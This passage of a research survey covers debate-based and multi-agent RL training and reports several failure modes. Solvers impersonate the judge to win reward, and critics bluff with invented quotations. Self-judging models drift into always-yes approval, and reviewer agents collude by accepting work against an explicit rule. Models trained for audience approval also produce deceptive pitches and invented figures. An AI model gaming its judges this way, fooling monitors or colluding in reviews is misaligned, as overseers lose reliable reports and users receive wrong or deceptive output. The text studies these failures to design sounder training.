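Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of known answers:

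(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is uncertain because it relies on a single RLVR run, while the debate figure combines four runs and the figure for the judge alone combines three. The percentage would have been 37% if the RLVR run's peak had been one point higher, and 57% if it had been one point lower. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak for the judge alone, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

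The larger difference came after the peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, but without one it fell while the reward kept rising. This stability is more useful than the extra two points, because on a task without known answers the trainer can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The trainer sees only the reward and, if it is still rising, will probably continue past the best version of the model.

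Accuracy lasted because the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct answers the judge accepts and the wrong ones it rejects. FP and FN count the wrong answers it accepts and the correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of them and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its coefficient is 0.58. If the solver then learns to be so persuasive that the judge accepts 74 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.24, while the judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%. In DeepMind's runs, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer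 with one.

Slower training may account for part of this. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly would take longer to learn to fool a judge. Running the judge alone at the same reduced rate would help separate the two explanations.

The debaters do seem to have stopped improving, though, rather than still being on their way to a collapse. The researchers matched solvers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Later critics beat the same solver more often during roughly the first quarter of training, and later solvers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither made consistent progress, and the researchers found no clear sign of the endless cycles that can occur in games like rock-paper-scissors.

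### Speaking for the judge

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert passages written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such passages by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and letter 8 is finished by lunch. The solver had to count the possible orders of the letters typed after lunch. It answered 128, then wrote a long commentary that called the players by the names in its instructions. It wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the logic clean. Near the end it wrote "To be REWARDED." The judge accepted the answer, but the correct number is 704, because letter 9 may already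 be typed, or may arrive at any point while the secretary works through the rest of the pile.

The judge's own written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the course of training, and its checks became more superficial.

With a critic present, the solver did not learn to impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic developed two habits, the first of which was to point out steps the solver really had skipped or failed to justify. This often convinced the judge. For example, one solution found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in a few sentences why it couldn't, and the judge confirmed this and rejected the answer.

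The critic's other habit was nitpicking, such as complaining that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. These complaints won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. When one critic claimed there was a contradiction in a correct solution about a geometric sequence, the judge checked the algebra and sided with the solver.

The critic's instructions made little difference to these results. In some runs, the researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in a run but rarely by the end, since confirming a solution earned it almost no reward. Critics told to give the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

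The reward could also override bad instructions. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong but convincing answers. Early in training, it sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs. Solving a problem correctly was apparently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. This is a mild test, because a model that has learned a bad goal may be harder to redirect than one that has only received a bad prompt.

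### A reply for a weaker judge

In a further experiment, DeepMind weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve the problems itself, so it depended more on what the debaters told it.

Without a critic, the solver quickly fooled the weakened judge. Adding a critic improved both the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique improved them further. With the reply, the solver trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply had shown no benefit with the normal judge in preliminary tests, probably because a single critique already kept that judge reliable.

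With the weakened judge, the debates became worse and the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. When the solver could reply, it answered in the same style and accused the critic of misrepresentation. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a reply, perhaps because the solver could point out false quotations.

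### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe longer critiques, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless something restricts the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

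The critic has an advantage because it plays second and sees the solution before attacking it, while the solver has to write something that can survive any attack. Some imbalance is useful because it pushes the solver to write overwhelmingly convincing solutions, but if the critic wins regardless of the answer, the solver has nothing to learn from.

A length limit also has a drawback. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a subtle flaw in a long proof may not be penalized even when the critic has found it.

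Finding errors does not seem to be the main difficulty. The team also trained the critic alone, using known answers and solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either problem would limit an honest critic, however good it is at mathematics.

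Several alternatives failed. Comparing solutions in pairs sped up the hacking, and asking the solver to write short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a faster decline. Preliminary runs that allowed draws or used a critic that didn't learn did no better than the judge alone. The team took this as evidence that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The fixed critic in RLAC had a similar weakness, since the generator learned to avoid the errors the critic looked for.

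Another result may explain why hacking spreads so easily. Models trained with RLVR earned much higher rewards on training problems than on new ones, but the gap was small for models trained with the judge. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap far more for RLVR. Learning to convince a judge seems to carry over to new problems more readily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the same trick works on every problem while each problem needs its own solution. If so, even a few hackable problems in a training set could teach a model tricks that it then uses everywhere.

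### Higher accuracy with a less reliable judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and got a less reassuring result. Kenton and colleagues compare this work with their own. A critic again raised the solver's accuracy above what a weak judge achieved alone, but it learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were correct, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic could speak twice, it sometimes agreed with the solution first and then attacked it in its final turn, after the solver's last chance to reply.

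Accuracy could rise while the judge's verdicts got worse, probably because training compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose harsh critiques reduce the average reward for a correct solution from 0.9 to 0.4, and for a wrong one from 0.5 to 0.1. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more than wrong ones, so the solver still learns to produce them. This works only while there is a gap between the two rewards. In DeepMind's runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time, which can remove that gap.

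The experiments differed in at least three ways that could explain the results:

- **Task.** Wells and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems that their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already mostly solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why they restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. DeepMind's problems were harder for its policy, which had more mathematics left to learn.
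- **Models.** DeepMind's judge started out about as good at the problems as the policy, and it reasoned at length. The weak judge in the other experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, was much less capable than the debaters. A stronger judge fell for harsh critiques too, but more slowly and less often.
- **Length of critiques.** A limit of 768 tokens allows a critique several times as long as DeepMind's maximum of 150 words.

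In both experiments, the critic learned to exploit the judge when it had enough freedom to do so. DeepMind's better result depended partly on limiting that freedom.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate without training any models. They used best-of-N selection, which draws several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge then read the debate about each solution and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

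If the solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that best-of-n selection picks the one with rank k is

(k / N)^n − ((k − 1) / N)^n

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top one has an 18% chance of being picked and the bottom one has almost none. Raising n imitates further training because it shifts probability towards solutions the judge rates highly. The researchers could also select the critiques that most lowered a solution's rating, which let them adjust the strength of each side separately.

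The experiment used 28 questions drawn from programming problems, visual puzzles, and proofs in the formal language Lean. Selecting solutions with the judge alone backfired on some tasks. On the programming problems, for example, the chosen solutions convinced the judge more often but were less likely to be correct. Adding an ordinary critic largely fixed this, and selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

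This result may not conflict with DeepMind's finding that a critic must learn alongside the solver. An ordinary critic may be enough for best-of-N, which can only choose among solutions the original model already writes. In training, a solver can discover a new trick, such as impersonating the judge, and refine it over many updates, moving away from whatever a fixed critic notices. The test was also small, because generating the debates cost about $500 per question, and Gould and colleagues say they can't rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

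### When a critic helps a judge

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can use that knowledge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this in May with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and the weaker one judged whether the answers were correct. A second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The experiment didn't train any of the models, so the critic got no reward for attacking correct answers.

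The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer and nobody replies. The gain is measured in macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the problem.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
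|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programs) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programs) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, though the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The small changes in the last two pairs could easily be due to chance.

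Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated these groups. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the last two pairs, it was no better than the judge alone. The judge also had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The judges in the last two pairs often just summarized the objection, and they checked the answer less often than when there was no critic. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so these results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

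Whether debate helped depended on how the critic compared with the judge. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in every pair, including the pairs where debate made no difference, so this more obvious explanation does not account for the results.

Debate helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to produce more like it.

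These conditions also help explain DeepMind's results. The normal judge went through the solution and the critique step by step, and the critic's bluffs often failed. The weakened judge couldn't do this and was easily swayed. The solver's reply helped with the weakened judge, whereas further rounds changed almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. The critics in that experiment could agree with a correct answer, so they made fewer false accusations that needed correcting. A trained critic has no reason to agree, and the reply lets the solver expose the critic's false accusations.

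For an essay, the second condition is probably harder to meet, because complaints about taste are as hard to check here as in RLAC. DeepMind tested only mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues warn that telling persuasive arguments from sound ones may be much harder when there is no objective answer.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

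| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The people and the models also started from very different positions, because most of the models already knew most of the answers. These models had little to learn from a debate and more chance of being misled. When the researchers instructed half the judges to hold a false belief, the models' starting accuracy fell to about 50%. In that setup, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 and 10 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, although the results do show that a debate can make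 a model's judgment worse.

People also did only modestly well, ending 8 points above the 50% they would have reached by guessing. People who heard from a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between the groups' final scores could be chance. People did better collectively. When Carro and colleagues combined their votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding more copies of the same model to a panel gave no such benefit, but a panel of seven different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate.

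Training on debates takes far more verdicts than people can supply, since DeepMind's judge voted eight times on every attempt. The judge will therefore usually be a model, and the trainer has to test beforehand whether debates make that model more accurate. Even if they do, the improvement may not last, because debaters that start out harmless can learn during training what the judge tends to believe.

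## When players gain by going easy on each other (collusion)

In DeepMind's debates, a critic that let a bad solution pass gave up reward because, apart from penalties for breaking rules, the two players' rewards added up to 1. In many other designs, both players gain from leniency, so they may stop checking each other.

Players can collude in this way without a secret agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that parties can collude without communicating, and that it may be hard to ascribe intent to simple AI systems. In training, collusion only requires that the same change in behavior raise both players' rewards.

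### Why a constant total prevents it

Suppose a generator and a critic always split a total reward of 1 and currently average 0.6 and 0.4. An arrangement that raised the generator's average to 0.7 would lower the critic's to 0.3, so the critic would do better by refusing. More elaborate deals, such as taking turns to win, can't raise both players' averages either, because averages over many rounds also add up to 1.

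The argument fails if the total can change. The table shows the payoffs for a flawed output under two reward rules.

| Reward rule | Critic objects | Critic approves |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed: only one player can win | Generator 0, critic 1 | Generator 1, critic 0 |
| Shared: both earn a point for an approved output | Generator 0, critic 0 | Generator 1, critic 1 |

The critic loses a point for approving the flawed output under the opposed rule but gains one under the shared rule. RARO had a milder version of this problem, since its two players' combined reward was higher for a tie than for a choice.

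The argument also applies only to players whose rewards add up to a constant. SpyRL's writers played a zero-sum game among themselves, but the voters earned their rewards separately, so writers and voters could still develop a code.

Some designers deliberately give agents a shared reward. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains one agent to talk to users and another to give it feedback, and both aim for safe answers that don't refuse harmless requests. Agents with a common goal can help each other reach it, but both can also gain from any mistake in how the trainer measures it.

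### A verifier that earns reward for being right

A verifier that earns reward for accurate verdicts has no reason to approve bad work, but it benefits from work that is easy to judge. Suppose serious attempts at a hard problem succeed 10% of the time, and the verifier judges them correctly 60% of the time. The verifier would judge a blank answer correctly every time, because a blank answer is always wrong.

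| Generator's output | Generator's reward | Verifier's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Blank answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A separate generator would still get more reward by trying (0.1 instead of 0). But if one model plays both roles and is trained to increase their combined reward, blank answers look better.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, describe this failure in a system that trains one 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to judge them. For each problem, the model writes four programs, then compares them in pairs and gives each program a score, v, between 0 and 1. Test runs show whether the program is correct (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The generator earns 1 for a program that passes every test. The verifier's reward for each program is

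1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

and the program averages this over the pair.

The researchers call the drift towards blank answers the "Empty Solution Loop". If the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs, it can earn an almost perfect reward by scoring empty ones near 0, and the generator may gradually start writing them. The effect would have to be indirect, because V1 rewards the text of a program only for passing the tests, but the verifier's training could still affect the generator through the weights they share. When all four attempts at a problem fail, their advantages are zero, so the generator's own reward does not discourage empty programs.

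To prevent this, V1 trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. If the generator wrote only blank programs, the verifier would have no pairs to earn rewards from. A smaller incentive to write blank programs remains, because a blank program paired with a correct one is still easy to reject.

The other failure, "Safe Bet Collapse", concerns the verifier alone. Without the 0.2 limit in the formula, a verifier could give every program a score of 0.5 and always earn 0.5. Singh and colleagues explain this as avoiding the risk of being very wrong. In terms of average reward, though, the middle score is never better than a confident one. If a program has a probability p of being correct, a score of v earns an average of

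p × v + (1 − p) × (1 − v)

When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for every v, so a verifier that can't yet tell good programs from bad ones gains nothing by moving its score away from 0.5. With the limit, a score of 0.5 gets no reward, while a confident guess still gets an average reward of 0.5. The verifier therefore has to guess confidently to be rewarded, and can then learn which of its guesses were right.

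With both fixes, the jointly trained model solved 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points more problems on three benchmarks than a model trained only to write programs. Both had the same budget of eight outputs per problem. These comparisons used the complete method, so they don't show how much each fix contributed.

### A model that approves its own work

Both rewards in V1 depend on test runs. The risk is greater when the model's own verdict determines its reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, examines this case using requests with several requirements. For example, a request might ask for exactly three bullet points and a mention of Paris, and forbid the word "travel". Another model turns the request into a checklist, and the policy judges its own response against each item. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of items the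 policy approves, so a response that meets two of the three requirements should earn 2/3.

The policy can raise this reward by writing better or by judging more leniently. Suppose it starts out meeting 60% of the requirements and judging them accurately:

| Change in the model | Requirements met | Requirements approved | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Writes better responses | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |
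| Approves everything | 60% | 100% | 1.0 |

Dash and colleagues call the last outcome "always-yes collapse". Once every response gets full marks, the policy has nothing left to learn from. On IFEval, a set of 541 requests whose requirements a program can check, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 steps of training on its own verdicts.

Another of their runs suggests that the shared weights caused the decline. When a frozen copy of the starting model acted as judge, the policy scored 73.8% after 200 steps, no worse than at the start. The frozen judge was too weak to improve the policy, but it couldn't become more lenient during training.

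The remedy keeps the shared weights and adds training to keep the judge strict:

- The model practices judging on examples with known labels.
- It also practices on its own recent responses, using its repeated votes as labels. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes approve it, and as unmet if at most 37.5% do.
- When a response fails any item, the program penalizes the votes that approved its items.

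The model reached 77.0% after 100 steps with eight votes per item, compared with 76.3% with three votes, and 75.6% with three votes and no practice on its own responses. The known labels are the only outside check, because the model's own votes can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

A separate judge worked much better. Policies trained with two larger models as judges reached 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps, and one trained with the program that checks the requirements reached 88.9%. Longer training may explain part of the gap. The runs with the remedy were also too short to show whether it would still work at step 400, by which point the original version had collapsed.

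### Two agents reviewing each other's work

Agents can also drift into approving each other without any training, by remembering what earned points before. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game to study this. Two agents, usually copies of one model, work together for ten episodes. Each episode works as follows:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with a limit of 200 characters per message.
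3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow it to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other agent's work. Logs typically run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, so they never fit, and the only permitted verdict is to reject.
4. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was really correct. They then write private notes, which they keep for later episodes.

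In this game, both agents always receive the same number of points, so neither gains from the other's mistakes. Any harm falls on whoever relies on their reviews.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) explains why the agents stop following the rule. In the paper's runs, an agent's work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it without the log earns the pair 8.7 points on average, compared with 1.3 for rejecting it. The table shows what each agent receives per episode.

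| | Second agent accepts | Second agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts | 17.4 | 10 |
| First agent rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

An agent that follows the rule usually learns afterwards that its verdict was wrong. By the fourth episode of one run, an agent had written in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". It then accepted and this time received positive feedback. Across the ten models Shi and colleagues tested, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs.

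### How large a penalty would have to be

A designer might try to train this behavior away by penalizing reviewers for accepting bad work. Suppose that accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + k) if it is wrong, where k is an extra penalty for the harm. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is correct and +1 if it is wrong. If the work is correct with probability p, the average rewards without a log are

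accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + k)

reject: −p + (1 − p)

Accepting earns more when 2p > (1 − p)(2 + k), which rearranges to

p > (2 + k) / (4 + k)

With no extra penalty, accepting is the better choice whenever the work is more likely right than wrong. Rejecting becomes better only when the penalty k exceeds (4p − 2) / (1 − p). At p = 0.87, this is 1.48 / 0.13, or about 11. It rises to 36 if the agents are right 95% of the time and to 196 at 99%, so a penalty that works today would stop working as the agents improved. A very large penalty also makes training noisy, because rare mistakes dominate the reward.

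PROVE instead rewards reviewers according to the evidence they had. A program compares the messages with the log and treats the log as delivered if at least 99% of it arrived word for word.

| What the reviewer received | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, an agent always does better by rejecting, however often the other agent is right. When agents can send the log, rejecting everything isn't the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more.

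### What training on evidence changed

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original points and feedback during play, and only the training reward changed. The researchers then tested the model on ten new sequences of ten episodes each. Both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes before training and 1.0% afterwards.

The agents' success at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% before to 86.5% after. This depended on also rewarding them for getting those tasks right. After four rounds of updates, task success was 86.7% with that reward and 80.8% without it.

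The trained agents mostly kept to the rule even with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of their verdicts, compared with 72.5% for untrained agents. They still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, and sometimes wrote notes proposing to relax the rule. After writing such a note, they accepted without the log in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% for untrained agents.

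The test shows that the agents learned to follow a rule, not that they learned to recognize bad work. When logs couldn't fit, the trained agents rejected almost all work, correct or not. In another version of the game, where the agents could send complete logs, the reported percentages imply that they accepted wrong work in 18 of 200 verdicts before training and 15 of 200 after. A third of the trained agents' verdicts still accepted work without a complete log, though in most of these cases the log was nearly complete or in a slightly different format.

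The researchers also tested only one model and one type of rule. The method should suit other rules that a program can check, such as approving code only after its tests pass. It would not help much with an essay, because no document could settle whether the essay was good.

### Approval that outlasts the reward

Removing the incentive to collude may not stop collusion once it has started. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) let pairs of agents play a version of the same game until both had accepted without the log in two episodes, then changed one condition at a time. After a notice that rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models tested.

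A penalty of 10 points for accepting without the log had no statistically significant effect over the next four episodes. Yet with the penalty, a correct acceptance earned nothing and a wrong one lost 10 points, while a rejection could earn 10 and never lost any. The agents seem to have been following a habit recorded in their memory instead of recalculating which choice would score best. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behavior in every pair.

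Letting the agents send complete logs had the same effect. Cahyono gave one agent in each pair faulty work, and the other accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The agents could still check work and did so when they had the evidence. Cahyono thinks it is reasonable for agents to accept a summary when a rule is impossible to follow, but a problem when they keep doing so after conditions change. On this view, "collusion" is a strong word for how the behavior starts.

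### When strict opponents produce nonsense

Two players who are strict opponents can't both gain by colluding, but one of them may be rewarded for ruining the game. In Language Self-Play, Challenger writes instructions for Solver, and Challenger's reward was originally the negative of Solver's average reward. A meaningless instruction can lower Solver's reward just as a difficult one can. This may be why some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense".

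Adding a quality rating to both players' rewards changes which instructions give Challenger the highest reward. Suppose Solver averages 2 points on a clear, difficult instruction and 1 point on a meaningless one. Challenger gets −2 and −1, so it prefers the meaningless one. If the exchanges then receive quality ratings of 6 and 1, Challenger's totals become 4 and 0, so it prefers the clear one.

The two players' rewards now add up to twice the quality rating, so both can gain at once. Challenger could, for example, write simple instructions that lead to neat answers. Challenger still loses whatever Solver gains from the main reward, which discourages this. The rating comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, so neither player can make it more lenient, although they could still fool it.

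The rating made little difference in the main experiment, but it may have mattered more in a second one, which started from a model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. That model's win rate against the original model fell from 40.9% to 40.0% with strictly opposed rewards and rose to 43.1% with the rating. The gap is only suggestive, because each figure has a sampling error of nearly two points. Even with the rating, the model got worse at the kind of requests that chatbot users write. The researchers attribute this to Challenger's structured instructions, which the quality criteria encourage.

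### Filtering the tasks instead of changing the reward

Bad tasks can also be kept out of training altogether. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared such a filter with changes to the reward. A *proposer* writes a short Python program and an input, and a *solver* predicts what the program will print. One 4-billion-parameter model plays both roles. The solver's reward comes in two versions:

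- **Real output.** The solver earns 1 if its prediction matches what the program prints.
- **Agreement.** The solver makes 16 predictions, and each earns the share of the group that gave the same answer. If all 16 agree, they all earn 1, even if they are wrong.

The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claims. When both players' rewards use the real output, the rewards add up to 1 on average for any given task. The filter admits a program only if it runs and prints the same output when run again.

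The researchers repeated the experiment in a simple language with 15 operations, where every valid program produces a single whole number. Before training, the solver was about 14% accurate on Python and 53% accurate on the simple language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python accuracy | Simple-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
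| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

The solver improved under every reward tested when the filter was used, even when it earned reward only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, accuracy on Python collapsed every time, including when both rewards used the real output.

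When the solver's reward used the real output, the proposer caused the collapse by writing programs with unpredictable results, such as ones that depend on the random order in which Python stores some data. Nobody can reliably predict what such a program will print, so the proposer wins and the solver learns nothing. In the simple language, which can't produce unpredictable programs, the same rewards left accuracy close to its starting level. Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is enough without a filter holds only where unpredictable tasks are possible.

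Solvers rewarded for agreement failed in both languages. On Python, they learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer almost every time, which earned nearly full reward. As in Soft-SVeRL, the model learned to satisfy a check that depended on its own outputs.

The researchers also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when the proposer's reward used the real output. They suggest this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which helped the solver settle on one answer. But both Python runs ended near zero, and in the simple language the solver finished at 38% with this proposer, compared with 18% with the other proposer. Using the real output may speed up the collapse without making the final result worse.

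Small failures in the filter were hard to detect from test accuracy. When the filter let through 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy stayed at about 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20%, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average that included other programming tasks remained slightly above its starting level, so a trainer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

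In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under a filter that stayed strict. A 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm, so either the timing matters or results vary considerably between runs.

A strict filter doesn't ensure a supply of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training set, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the older ones. Essay prompts also have no equivalent of running a program twice, so a judge would have to decide which prompts were worth answering, and the proposer could learn to write prompts that suited the judge.

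## Winning the judge without doing the task better (exploitation)

In exploitation, players compete in earnest, but the easiest way to win is to take advantage of the judge's mistakes. The critics that won DeepMind's debates through sheer length did this. Constant-sum rewards prevent collusion, where players gain by not competing, but they don't prevent exploitation, because a player can still take reward from its opponent by fooling the judge.

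### Getting worse at a steady 50%

Suppose two models write travel plans that are each worth 8 out of 10 to a traveler. One model then starts falsely claiming that local guides have checked its plan. The traveler relies on the claim and doesn't confirm the train times, so the plan's true quality drops to 6. But the judge can't check the claim and gives the plan 3 extra points for it.

| Who makes the false claim | True quality (A, B) | Judge's scores (A, B) | A's win rate |
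|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 50% |
| Only A | 6, 8 | 9, 8 | 100% |
| Both | 6, 6 | 9, 9 | 50% |

Once A makes the claim, B loses every match until it does the same. The last row is an equilibrium, since a model that stopped making the claim would lose. Both plans are now worse than at the start, but the win rate is the same. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) studies programs that evolve by fighting each other. It takes its name from a similar idea in biology, that organisms must keep evolving just to maintain their fitness relative to others.

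A win rate against a rival can't reveal the decline because it measures only the difference between the two. Playing against a saved copy of the original model doesn't help either, because the new plans would beat the old ones every time under the same judge, which would look like progress. Detecting the decline requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge's mistakes.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

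El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience's approval makes models less honest. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Training worked as follows:

1. The model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two messages based on it. Its instructions told it to stay faithful to the source.
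2. Twenty simulated audience members read both messages, commented on them and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, using short character descriptions such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The model learned to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

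The audience saw the messages but not the sources, so it couldn't tell a real detail from an invented one. In one example, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

El and Zou measured misconduct by having GPT-4o answer a fixed question about each message. For sales, the question was whether the pitch involved unfair or deceptive practices. For disinformation, it was whether the message contained numbers not in the source. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the source article gave it as at least 78. The disinformation test catches invented figures but misses other falsehoods, and it would also count a true figure that the model added from memory.

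The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Nobody bought anything in the simulation, so the "sales" figure means that the trained model's pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with the original model's, 6.3 points more than half. The 6.3% and 14.0% figures also come from different versions of the training. The version that won 56.3% of comparisons increased deception by only 5.7%.

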